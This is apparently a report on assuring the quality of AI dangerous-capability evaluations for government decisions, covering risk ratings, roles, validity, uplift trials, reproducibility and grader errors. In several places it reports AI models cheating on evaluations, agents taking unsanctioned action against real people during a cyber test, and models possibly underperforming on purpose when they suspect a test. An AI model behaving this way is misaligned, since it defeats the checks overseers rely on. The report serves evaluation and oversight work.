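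Agent evaluations look risky on most of the factors that concern the work itself. The methods are new and complex, and the tasks may come from a benchmark built to compare AI models rather than to inform a release decision. Errors aren't rare either. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an AI model that cheats can pass a task without having the skill the task is supposed to measure.

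A risk matrix combines these considerations by plotting how severe the effect of an error would be against how likely an error is. Each cell gives a level of risk, and the Government Analysis Function sets a response for each level. A department can tolerate very low and low risks while carrying on with its planned checks. It should tolerate a medium risk only with the commissioner's agreement, and should not tolerate a high risk if more checking can reduce it. If checking can't reduce it, the department must consider stopping the work or transferring the risk. If the work still has to go ahead, the commissioner should fully understand the danger. An analyst usually can't change how much harm an error would do, so extra assurance works mainly by making errors less likely.

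The same 40 tasks could land in quite different cells, depending on how officials use the result. Departments set their own scales, so the ratings below are only one reasonable reading:

| Use of the result | Effect of an error | Likelihood of an error that matters | Risk | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background trend figure | Small | Moderate | Low | A second analyst checks the result and the versions used |
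| One input to a regulator's warning | Moderate | Moderate | Medium | The above, plus review by a subject expert outside the team |
| Sole basis for withdrawing an AI model | Severe | High | High | The above, plus outside review of the design and result before anyone acts |

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight AI models (those that anyone can download and run) trailed the leading closed models in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Few individual decisions would change if the true gap were 8 months, but a trend figure like this can turn up in dozens of briefings. The Government Analysis Function warns that analysis with many uses may need more assurance than any one decision would suggest, which is a reason to rate this figure low risk rather than very low risk.

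A regulator considering a warning to electricity companies, for example, would probably also have reports of real attacks and advice from security agencies. Each piece of evidence then needs less checking than it would alone, although the evidence as a whole still needs a good deal of checking.

In the withdrawal case, no other evidence could expose a mistake. A mistaken withdrawal would deprive the developer of revenue and its customers of a service they may depend on, while a mistaken decision not to withdraw would leave a dangerous tool in circulation. Small errors also matter more here, because a few percentage points could put the result on the wrong side of a threshold. The commissioner, unlike the analyst, can reduce the risk by gathering other evidence so that the decision no longer depends on a single test. The release decision in the running example depends almost entirely on the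 200 attempts, which is why the specification rates it as high risk.

The checks in the table are cumulative. An outside expert reviewing an evaluation's design may not notice that a script counted one task twice, so the simpler checks are still needed.

### The four roles

The AQuA Book divides the work among four roles. A team or committee can fill a role, but one person must be accountable for it.

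- The commissioner requests the analysis, sets the requirements and eventually accepts the work as fit for purpose. Under *GovS 010*, the commissioner is also accountable to a named person for how the results are used and circulated.
- The analyst designs the work, carries it out, checks it, and acts on what the assurer finds.
- The assurer reviews the analyst's checks, adds others where necessary, reports errors, and tells the approver whether the work was properly scoped, carried out and documented.
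- The approver scrutinises the work of both and confirms that it was properly assured.

In quick or simple work, one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. How independent the assurer should be from the analyst depends on the importance, size and complexity of the analysis. An immediate colleague might be able to assure a trend figure, but not an analysis used to justify a withdrawal.

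In the running example, the commissioner is the departmental director responsible for the release decision. The analyst is the head of the cyber team at the government institute. The assurer is a named specialist at an outside evaluator that had no part in building the tasks, and the approver is the department's senior analyst. The developer holds none of these roles, but it provides access to the AI model, answers technical questions, and may point out errors.

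Under this arrangement, the people who run the test do not make the policy decision. That suits UK AISI, which did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", as techUK (2024) reported when the institute set out its approach. The approver only confirms that the result was properly checked, and can do so while disagreeing with the release.

Governments don't always control the terms of a test. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists setting up voluntary agreements with developers among the American centre's functions. Under such an agreement, a developer may offer only a few days of access, or an AI model with its safeguards still on. The specification should record these limits because they affect which conclusions the result can support.

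#### When the developer is both analyst and assurer

Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, said that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework", in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Even an honest developer can miss errors in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it usually hopes for a low score and careless testing tends to produce one. Suppose that the scoring script in the running example wrongly rejected 16 correct answers because of a stray space. The true count would then be 42 successes out of 200, or 21%, which would put the AI model over the threshold even before anyone calculated an upper bound. An assurer would have to go back through the 174 recorded failures, which the team that wrote the script and was pleased with 13% would have little reason to do.

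A developer could technically comply with the AQuA Book by giving the two roles to separate teams. The Government Analysis Function even allows an outside body to act as analyst, assurer and approver on work that a department has commissioned. But both teams would still answer to the same executives and share an interest in the same release date. That is too little separation for a high-risk decision, so a department that relies on the developer's figures should appoint its own assurer with access to the transcripts.

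#### When an institute checks its own work

A government institute has no product to sell, which removes one source of bias. In 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, described itself as an independent evaluator and kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But an institute that is independent of developers still can't independently check its own results. Staff who have spent months building a set of tasks may share blind spots about it, and outsiders can't find faults by chance when the methods are confidential.

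In 2026 the AI Security Institute had to disclose a failure in its own testing. Its *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute then committed to an independent review with the outside evaluator METR, according to Information Security Buzz. The incident concerned the test's security rather than the accuracy of a score, but it shows that a specialist team can misjudge its own set-up. An assurer appointed at the start can object to the set-up before the first run.

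*GovS 010* describes three levels of assurance: checks by the analysts, peer review by competent people who are independent of the team's management, and, where appropriate, audit by an independent body. An institute can reach the second level with its own staff, and for many results that is enough. The third level requires an outside body, and the Government Analysis Function suggests another department, a university, a contractor or the Government Actuary's Department. Few of these are likely to have people who both understand agent evaluations and hold the necessary security clearance, so a department would benefit from finding an assurer before it needs one.

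#### Work commissioned from outside

A department remains accountable for outside work even if the contractor fills every role except commissioner. The Government Analysis Function wants the commissioner to be fully informed of the risks, through the contractor's written risk assessments and joint assessments during the project. In practice, the contract for an evaluation should give the department's assurer a right to the logs, the scoring script and the failed attempts, because the department could not otherwise check the result for which it is accountable.

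### Urgent analysis

The obvious objection to this process is that AI moves too fast for it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights, the files needed to run it, publicly available by 27 July. After that, no government could have recalled the model. A four-week evaluation started at release would have finished too late to influence the decision to publish the weights.

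A department can do most of the work before it knows which AI model will come next, including choosing the tasks, testing the scoring script, agreeing the threshold and appointing the assurer. For repeat runs of the same analysis, the Government Analysis Function advises concentrating assurance on version control and on the data and settings of each run. The second evaluation should therefore need much less checking than the first, provided the tasks are still hard enough to be informative.

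When even that takes too long, the AQuA Book allows for urgent analysis that cannot follow every step. It refers analysts to the Government Data Quality Hub's *Urgent data quality assurance guidance* (2021), a last resort for use only where the risk from poor quality is smaller than the risk of acting slowly. A warning about an AI model that anyone will be able to download in four days might well meet this condition, but withdrawing a model that has been on sale for a year with no sign of misuse probably would not.

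A team working under these rules could leave out external review, a second benchmark, tests with larger computing budgets and much of the technical documentation, but the AQuA Book would still require a separate assurer, basic documentation for users and a description of limitations. The Government Statistical Service's *Tips for urgent quality assurance of ad-hoc statistical analysis* (2020) likewise keeps peer review by someone else in the team and sign-off by the team's head, however short the time.

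These tips do not apply to business-critical analytical models, for which the Government Statistical Service refers analysts to the AQuA Book. An evaluation that was the sole basis for withdrawing an AI model would probably count as business-critical, since an error could have serious legal and economic consequences. Urgency is therefore a weaker excuse in this case, although ministers may be most inclined to use it here. If they have to act within days, a temporary restriction with a fixed end date would be easier to defend than a permanent one, because it leaves time for a full evaluation.

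Under the urgent guidance, the minimum checks are to confirm that labels match the data, consider where errors could have entered, look for missing, duplicated or implausible records, and compare the findings with similar work. Two people could do these checks for the running example in a day. They would confirm which version of the AI model produced the answers, check that there are exactly 200 attempts, 5 for each task, and read the transcripts of any task that the model solved suspiciously fast.

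A team that skips steps has to disclose more. It should tell users which checks it made and what they found, good or bad, what it had no time to examine, and what it gave up for speed. The Government Analysis Function wants this in an assurance statement, a short document on the checks behind an analysis and its known limits. For a one-week version of the running example, the statement might record that a second analyst re-ran the scoring script and read 20 transcripts, that nobody outside the institute reviewed the tasks, and that nobody tried a larger computing budget, so the true success rate may be higher than reported. These disclosures must accompany the result. Otherwise, someone could take a figure produced in a hurry for a temporary restriction and reuse it months later, without its caveats, in advice on something else.

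The Kimi K3 case shows how much of this a government body can manage in a week. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, seven days after the model's release. The assessment found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American model. The institutes called the results preliminary and explained that the way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited them to a selection of tests. They also disclosed that their overall estimate of its cyber capability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and therefore had a wider confidence interval than the estimates for other models. These disclosures about the test are useful, but the institutes did not state who had checked the work or which of their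 usual checks they had left out, so an official could not tell from the published assessment how much quality assurance it had received.

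## Checking that the test measures the danger

Even if every score in the Kimi K3 assessment was correct, an official would still have to work out what reaching step 17 of a simulated attack implies for a real company's network. This is a matter of validation, which has two parts. Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept the evaluators had in mind. External validity is how well the results hold outside test conditions. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to demonstrate external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposed rules for human uplift studies on an older framework that includes both.

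If the 40 cyber tasks in the running example had confusing instructions, a skilled AI model might fail because it misread them, and the score would partly measure reading comprehension. Even with clear instructions, if nobody defended the network, the score could be a good measure of hacking skill but a poor guide to attacks on a company with a security team.

### From a score to a claim about harm

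*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers who use an evaluation to show that an AI model is safe should state and defend the assumptions behind it. For a model that already exists, the paper names three: that the evaluators considered all the relevant ways it could cause harm, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. The table below lists these and a few other assumptions in the order an official would rely on them.

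| Step | Assumption | What an assurer can check |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to performance in the test | The scoring was correct and the AI model did not cheat | Re-mark a sample and read transcripts |
| From performance to best performance | The elicitation was adequate and the AI model did not hold back | Rerun failed tasks with more computing or better tools, and look for signs that the AI model suspected a test |
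| From best performance to capability | The tasks cover the capability, and an AI model that had it would pass them | Break the results down by type of task, and have people attempt the same tasks |
| From capability to use in the real world | Real users and real conditions would not make the AI model much more effective | Run an uplift study, or let skilled people work with the AI model |
| From use to harm | The analysts considered every important way the AI model could help an attacker | Ask outside specialists for their own list before showing them the analysts' list |

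The wording in the table suits a low score, because low scores require most of the assumptions. If an AI model breaks into 30 of 40 servers without cheating, it can break into servers like those, even if the elicitation was poor. Evaluators who report a low score have to show that it doesn't understate what the model can do.

The assumption about stand-ins is also demanding, because failing a test shows that an AI model can't do the real thing only if the real thing is impossible without the skill tested. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single unanticipated way of doing the real thing would invalidate the argument. In the running example, the AI model might be bad at breaking into servers but good at writing messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords. The specification left out attacks that depend on deceiving people, so no score on the 40 tasks can rule them out.

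An average can hide a dangerous ability too. The 26 successes could consist of 20 in 50 attempts at finding a flaw in a server (40%) and 6 in 150 attempts at everything else (4%). An attacker who can do the rest alone would care only about the first figure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to identify the components of an ability and measure each one. It also warns that automated marking encourages evaluators to test abilities that a machine can easily score. A script can check whether an AI model retrieved a hidden string, but it would have more trouble judging whether a security team would have noticed the intrusion. This limitation matters here because the department chose the rate per attempt on the assumption that defenders would notice a failure.

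### The assumptions log

In the AQuA Book's system, the place for these points is the assumptions log, a running record of the assumptions behind an analysis. One entry for the running example might read as follows:

- Assumption: a serious attacker would not give the AI model a larger computing budget than the testers did.
- Basis: an estimate by the department's security advisers.
- Owner: the commissioner, who signed the specification that fixed the budget.
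- Effect if wrong: the success rate that matters is higher than 13%.
- Check: the assurer reruns some of the failed tasks with ten times the budget.
- Status: open until the assurer reports in week four.

The assurer can use each assumption's effect and basis to decide where to start. An assumption that rests on one person's judgement and could reverse the decision deserves more time than a well-supported one that could shift the score by a point.

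Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want much more than a log of assumptions. They propose that developers publish their assumptions where that is safe, that outside experts review the reasons for them, and that regulators be able to halt development if the reasons are inadequate. They say nobody can yet justify some of these assumptions, especially for AI models that might cause harm on their own initiative, so a strict version of the rule could stop a good deal of current work. A department can adopt the list of assumptions and the outside review without the power to halt development. How to handle a weak assumption is a policy decision, which belongs to the commissioner under the AQuA Book's division of roles.

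They list seven further assumptions for using today's results to predict what the next AI model will do. One, which they think nobody can robustly justify at present, is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for evaluators to catch them. The log for the running example should therefore confine the result to the version the institute tested. A department that wants to know about the developer's next AI model has to test that model.

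### One virology test, two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires the model to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

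Guessing is much less likely to succeed in the second format. On a question with five options, a random guess finds a single right answer 20% of the time but the exact set of right answers only about 3% of the time. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its saturation point, beyond which greater ability no longer produces a higher score. OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole 9-point gap. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

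The harder format is clearly better for a government that wants to know whether a new AI model is more dangerous than the last one. It is less obvious which format better reflects the threat, since someone with a failed experiment may need only one fix that works. An assurer should ask whether the score will be used to compare models or to judge how close the test is to the threat. When two AI models of different ages get the same score, the assurer should also ask for a harder version of the test before accepting that they are equally capable.

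### Human baselines

A score of 44% on the test is higher than most virologists achieve. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the test makers' finding that the leading AI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. Without a human baseline, a reader can't tell whether a low percentage reflects a weak AI model or a hard test. NIST lists the lack of relevant baselines among its open measurement questions.

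A baseline is useful only if the people and the AI model did roughly the same task. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the virology comparison was uneven. The experts had to select every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one, which made the model look better by comparison. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' baseline had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. Beating them under those conditions is impressive, but a real laboratory has more time and more people.

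Reed and colleagues describe expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, because an AI model that does worse than experts on a fair test probably can't replace an expert. A score above that threshold can't rule out the risk, but it also doesn't prove that the model would help a beginner make a weapon. Finding that out requires studying what happens when beginners use the model.

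### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. After everyone had received four hours of training in using AI models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

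The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

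Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio between the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not significant. There was also no significant difference on any individual task when the researchers counted everyone who took part. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

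A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there was no difference. The interval is compatible with AI access cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks were far harder than they or their advisers expected. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

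Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis that they had not planned beforehand. It suggested that AI access makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A department could reasonably cite the trial as evidence against a very large effect on beginners in 2025, but not as proof that AI models gave no help.

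The trial is a good example of assurance in some respects. The researchers lowered the success threshold for virus production after the study, but they did so before anyone knew which group was which, and they disclosed it. They also stated the design's limits. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, so the results can't show whether anyone could complete a whole project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

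### Why the benchmark and the laboratory disagree

A second uplift study makes it unlikely that the gap arose because the high benchmark scores came from newer AI models. Zhang and colleagues gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. The AI models available included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which belong to the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline.

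An assurer would want the log to record that study's weaknesses. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them supplied the results on the multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between working with and without AI models. A few participants also found questions from two of the benchmarks online. But the effect is large and suggests that the kind of task explains much of the disagreement. AI models helped beginners a lot with answering biology questions and much less, if at all, with completing hands-on work.

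One reading is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing and watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this reading. However, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task and showed that AI models also gave bad advice on parts of the work that needed no manual skill. In the original count, only 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right DNA fragments finished the task (21%), which seemed to reflect poor technique.

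The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong fragments and 4 more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Nobody can know how the other 31 would have fared with good advice, so the true obstacle may lie between the two accounts. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, also found that AI models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. The team expects that a new trial could show more uplift.

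Each kind of evidence supports a different claim. A benchmark score above the expert level shows that the AI model can produce answers that would be useful to someone who knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong reply. It can't show that a beginner would get those answers or act on them successfully. The laboratory trial measured what beginners achieved, which is much closer to the danger, but it covered one group over eight weeks and used AI models that are now well behind the frontier. A department that used the trial to rule out biological uplift from a 2026 AI model would be assuming that a year of progress made no difference, and Rodriguez and colleagues have given a specific reason to doubt that assumption.

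NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is still open for comment. "SI" here means AI in general. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIH defines the new term broadly enough to cover ordinary AI systems.

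### Weak elicitation

A low score can result from testers getting less out of the AI model than an attacker would. The prompts may suit a different model, or the testers may have chosen a low setting for reasoning effort, which limits how long the model works on a problem before it answers. The company hosting the model may also be running a degraded version without the testers' knowledge. The Network advises evaluators to try a few items first and investigate if the results are far from the developer's own.

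Refusals are another source of false reassurance. When Zhang and colleagues ran AI models alone on one set of virology tasks, they scored each refusal as zero. This is reasonable for measuring what the public would get from a product, but it can understate a model's ability, which an attacker who gets past the refusals could use. In the running example, the institute switched off the safeguards, but an AI model may still refuse because of its training. The assurer should therefore count how many of the 174 failures were refusals.

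Nobody can prove that elicitation reached the limit of an AI model's ability. For deliberate misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest getting around this by giving testers advantages that attackers lack. If testers can use a version without safety training and train it further on the task, and it still fails, a member of the public with monitored access will probably fail too. The argument is weaker if anyone can download the model's weights, because attackers can then do the extra training themselves. It doesn't work at all for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, because there is no weaker human user to compare with, so testers would have to get close to the model's true limit.

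Ordinary users are often bad at elicitation as well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI model to analyse, although heavier users did no better at growing cells. An uplift study with beginners therefore measures what beginners get from an AI model after a few hours' training. An attacker who has practised for months might get much more.

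### AI models that suspect a test

An AI model may also behave differently if its instructions suggest that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart raise the possibility that a model could deliberately underperform. Evaluators can't simply assume that a model mistook a test for real work, though a model that recognizes a test won't necessarily underperform on purpose.

The Network asks evaluators to report any statement by the AI model that it suspects it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the result. It adds that an AI model may recognise a test without saying so, and that researchers don't yet have an established way to measure unspoken awareness.

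An assurer can look for signs that the AI model does worse when it suspects a test. The running example has five attempts at each task, so the assurer can compare attempts at the same task in which the model did and didn't mention a test. Comparing across tasks would be misleading, since artificial-looking tasks might be both harder and more likely to raise suspicion. The institute could also remove obvious cues, such as a server named "target", and see whether the success rate rises. If nothing changes, the assurer has some reassurance that the model isn't underperforming in a crude way, but very little that it isn't hiding its suspicion and failing consistently.

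### Before a result may rule out a capability

The test recorded 26 successes in 200. If 14 of the 174 failures (8%) had been successes, the observed rate would have been 20%. Even fewer additional successes would be enough to block the release, because the department's rule applies to the upper bound, which also allows for sampling error. A modest weakness in the test could therefore reverse the decision.

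The assurer should agree the following checks with the analyst before the first run, including the finding that would prevent a "rule out".

| Check in the running example | Finding that blocks a "rule out" |
|---|---|
| Outside specialists list the stages of the attacks that the department fears, then match the 40 tasks to them | An important stage has no tasks, or the AI model does much better at one stage than overall |
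| Professional security testers attempt ten of the tasks under the same limits | Most of them fail too, so the tasks are too hard to show that the AI model is weak |
| The institute runs the free tools that attackers already have on all 40 tasks, without the AI model | The tools do far worse than 13%, which undermines the reason for choosing 20% |
| A second team tries to improve the prompts and tools, practising on other tasks | Its version solves many tasks that the first one failed |
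| The assurer reruns ten unsolved tasks with ten times the computing budget | The AI model now solves several of them |
| The assurer counts refusals and compares attempts with and without signs of suspicion | Refusals are common, or the AI model does worse when it mentions a test |
| Skilled testers work together with the AI model on ten tasks | Together they succeed far more often than either does alone |

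The first three checks don't need the AI model, so the institute can finish them before it gets access and reuse them in later evaluations. The rest are harder to fit into the one week between the analyst's result and the assurer's findings. A second team could start them on the day access begins, alongside the main test. If the assurer has time for only one of the remaining checks, the one with the larger computing budget is probably the best choice, since it is easy to run and addresses a known weakness of agent tasks.

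Some of these findings would call for judgement. Suppose the AI model solves 2 of the 10 unsolved tasks with ten times the budget. An attacker might not use that much, and the specification sets a fixed budget, so the 13% still correctly answers the department's question. But the new result makes the log entry on attackers' budgets doubtful, and the commissioner needs to know this before relying on the figure.

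If the result passes every check, the assurer can support a statement such as "With safeguards off and this computing budget, the release version showed no sign of reaching the 20% threshold on tasks of this kind, and our attempts to improve its performance made little difference." The assurer could not support "the AI model cannot carry out cyber-attacks", because that claim would also cover deception, larger budgets and kinds of attack that nobody tested. If a check fails, or is still open in week four, the department can fall back on its specification, limit the AI model to vetted customers and use the second round of testing, due within eight weeks, to settle the point.

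## Checking that the result is correct and can be reproduced

Once an assurer is satisfied that the 40 tasks resemble the attacks a department fears, they still have to check that the AI model succeeded 26 times. In an agent evaluation, this verification involves much more than checking the arithmetic. A script may have marked a correct answer as wrong, or the AI model may have passed a task by finding the answer online.

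### Recomputing, rerunning and rebuilding

"Reproducing" a result can mean three kinds of check, which take very different amounts of effort. The easiest is to recompute the score. A second person takes the stored transcripts of all 200 attempts, applies the scoring rules again and compares the counts. In the running example this might take a day or two, and it doesn't require access to the AI model. It can expose an arithmetic slip, a duplicated task, a transcript from the wrong version of the AI model, or an attempt that the script marked wrongly, but it can't show whether the 200 attempts were typical.

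Rerunning the test means giving the same AI model the same 40 tasks under the same settings, so it mainly requires computing power and continued access to the model. A rerun can reveal that the first result depended on something nobody wrote down, such as a server that kept timing out. The new count will rarely be exactly 26, though. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 AI models reported that the same agent frequently produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. The analyst and the assurer should therefore agree beforehand how big a difference would count as a failure to reproduce. A rerun also repeats any fault in the test itself, such as a script that rejects correct answers because of a stray space.

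Another team rebuilds the test by writing its own tasks, tools and scoring rules from the specification, without seeing the originals. This could take several specialists weeks or months, but it is the best way to find out whether the conclusion depends on choices the original team made without noticing. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes reproducing results, where the same method gives statistically similar values, from reproducing the inference, where different set-ups lead to similar conclusions. A minister relies on the inference, so the two teams' percentages may differ somewhat as long as both lead to the same decision about release.

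If two teams' results lead to different decisions, it can be hard to say which team is right. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 AI models on four tests of how safely agents behave. Grok 4.20 ranked least safe on two tests and safest on another, and no two tests' rankings agreed to a statistically significant degree. This is partly because the comparison included only 12 models. The tests also covered different risks, so each may have measured its own risks accurately. Two teams that want to compare results on cyber capability need to start from the same specification, including the computing budget and the kinds of attack it leaves out.

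Checking should also be proportionate to risk. An assurer should recompute any result that officials will use. A rerun is reasonable for a medium-risk use, and a high-risk decision justifies at least a partial rebuild, for example ten new tasks from an outside team. In the running example, the assurer could recompute the score in week four, but the outside team would have to start writing the tasks before the institute gets access to the AI model.

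### Reproducible analytical pipelines

Government statisticians used to assemble many publications by hand, copying figures from a database into a spreadsheet and then into a report. Each copy could introduce an error, and whoever took over the work often couldn't tell where a number had come from. Many teams have since moved to reproducible analytical pipelines (RAP). They write the steps from raw data to final table as code and keep it in a version-control system, which records each change, who made it and when. Colleagues review the changes, and automated tests check that the code still works. Anyone with the data can then rerun the pipeline and get the same table.

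The Government Analysis Function suggests making more use of RAP tools as the analysis becomes more complex and risky, from a "minimal viable" version to a full one. It also describes a data log and a decisions log, which are kept with the assumptions log. The team uses the decisions log to record what it decided, when and why, and who made and signed off each decision.

Most of an agent evaluation is already code, which makes it well suited to this approach. But a pipeline that begins with a table of passes and fails begins too late, because the table already contains any scoring errors. It should begin with the transcripts. For the running example, the institute would keep these records:

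| Record | What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI model version | Exact identifier, dates of access, state of the safeguards | Someone applies the 13% to a later version with the same name |
| Prompts | Full text of the general instructions and all 40 task descriptions | A rerun with different wording gives a different score |
| Tools | Copies of the test machines, software versions, network permissions | An updated tool makes a task easier or impossible |
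| Budget | Limits on time, steps and amount of text for each attempt | A rerun with a higher limit looks like a gain in ability |
| Grader | Version of the scoring script or, for an AI grader, its version and instructions | Nobody can tell whether the AI model or the marking changed |
| Random settings | Temperature, plus the starting number for any random process that accepts one | Reruns vary more or less than the original did |
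| Transcripts | Every message, command and output, including crashed and discarded attempts | Nobody can recompute the score or look for cheating |
| Code | Everything that ran the test and calculated the result | An error in the calculation stays hidden |
| Change log | Each change since the commissioner signed the specification, with its date, reason and author | The team could drop awkward tasks after seeing the results |

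### When the AI model is no longer available

A department that keeps its data and code can usually rerun an economic forecast years later. It can't count on rerunning an evaluation of a hosted AI model, which runs on the developer's computers. The developer may change the model or its default settings under the same product name, and eventually withdraws old versions. An institute with special access, for example to a version without safeguards, may lose that access before the model is withdrawn. Open-weight models are the exception, because the institute can store the model files.

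For a hosted AI model, the transcripts may be the only lasting evidence. Evaluators can also use them to answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the test. In 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search transcripts it had collected for other purposes, and found cases of cheating that it could not have found from a table of scores. People then confirmed these cases by reading the transcripts.

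Even a careful institute may have gaps in its records. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because the institute did not have full access to their reasoning. The log should state gaps like this. A government could also require the developer, as a condition of testing, to keep the tested version available for, say, a year.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want every safety claim to come with a scope statement. It would specify which system the evaluators tested (for example, an early training version, the launch version or the product as customers receive it), whether they tested it offline or in live use, which components were active, and what uncertainties apply. The Government Analysis Function similarly wants documentation to state whether an analysis has a limited lifespan or depends on particular conditions.

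### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

Widely used agent tests have had large errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten of these tests. Seven had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it. Seven had flawed scoring, so a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had done the task.

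One of the ten, τ-bench, includes deliberately impossible customer-service tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Weak tests in KernelBench, another programming benchmark, overstated success by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, and cut its overestimate by 33 points. Errors of 31 or 33 points are larger than the 13% result and the 20% threshold in the running example.

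Most of these faults made agents look more capable than they were. Faults that lower scores also occur, and a department that worries mainly about wrongful release should look harder for those. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes a program that solves each task automatically, to show that the task works. An assurer could adapt this by checking that a known solution passes each of the 40 tasks and that an agent that does nothing fails them all. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in a trial run. If an agent fails easy tasks, the tasks may be broken, and if it passes only the hard ones, it may have found a shortcut.

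*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares AI graders with human markers using a "discrepancy rate", the share of tasks on which the two disagree about pass or fail. The rate excludes cases that the human could not classify, which were often the hardest to judge, so it may make the grader look more reliable than it is. The human markers could also consult the AI graders' verdicts, which may have made the two more likely to agree. An assurer should mark the sample before seeing the AI grader's verdicts.

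A single rate of agreement can be badly misleading when successes are rare. In the running example, a grader that marked every attempt as a failure would agree with a perfect human marker 87% of the time but miss all 26 successes. The assurer should therefore report wrongful passes and wrongful failures separately. It is feasible to read all 26 passes, and a random sample of the 174 failures may be enough. If the script had wrongly rejected 16 correct answers, so that the true success rate was 21%, a sample of 30 failures would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

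### AI models that cheat

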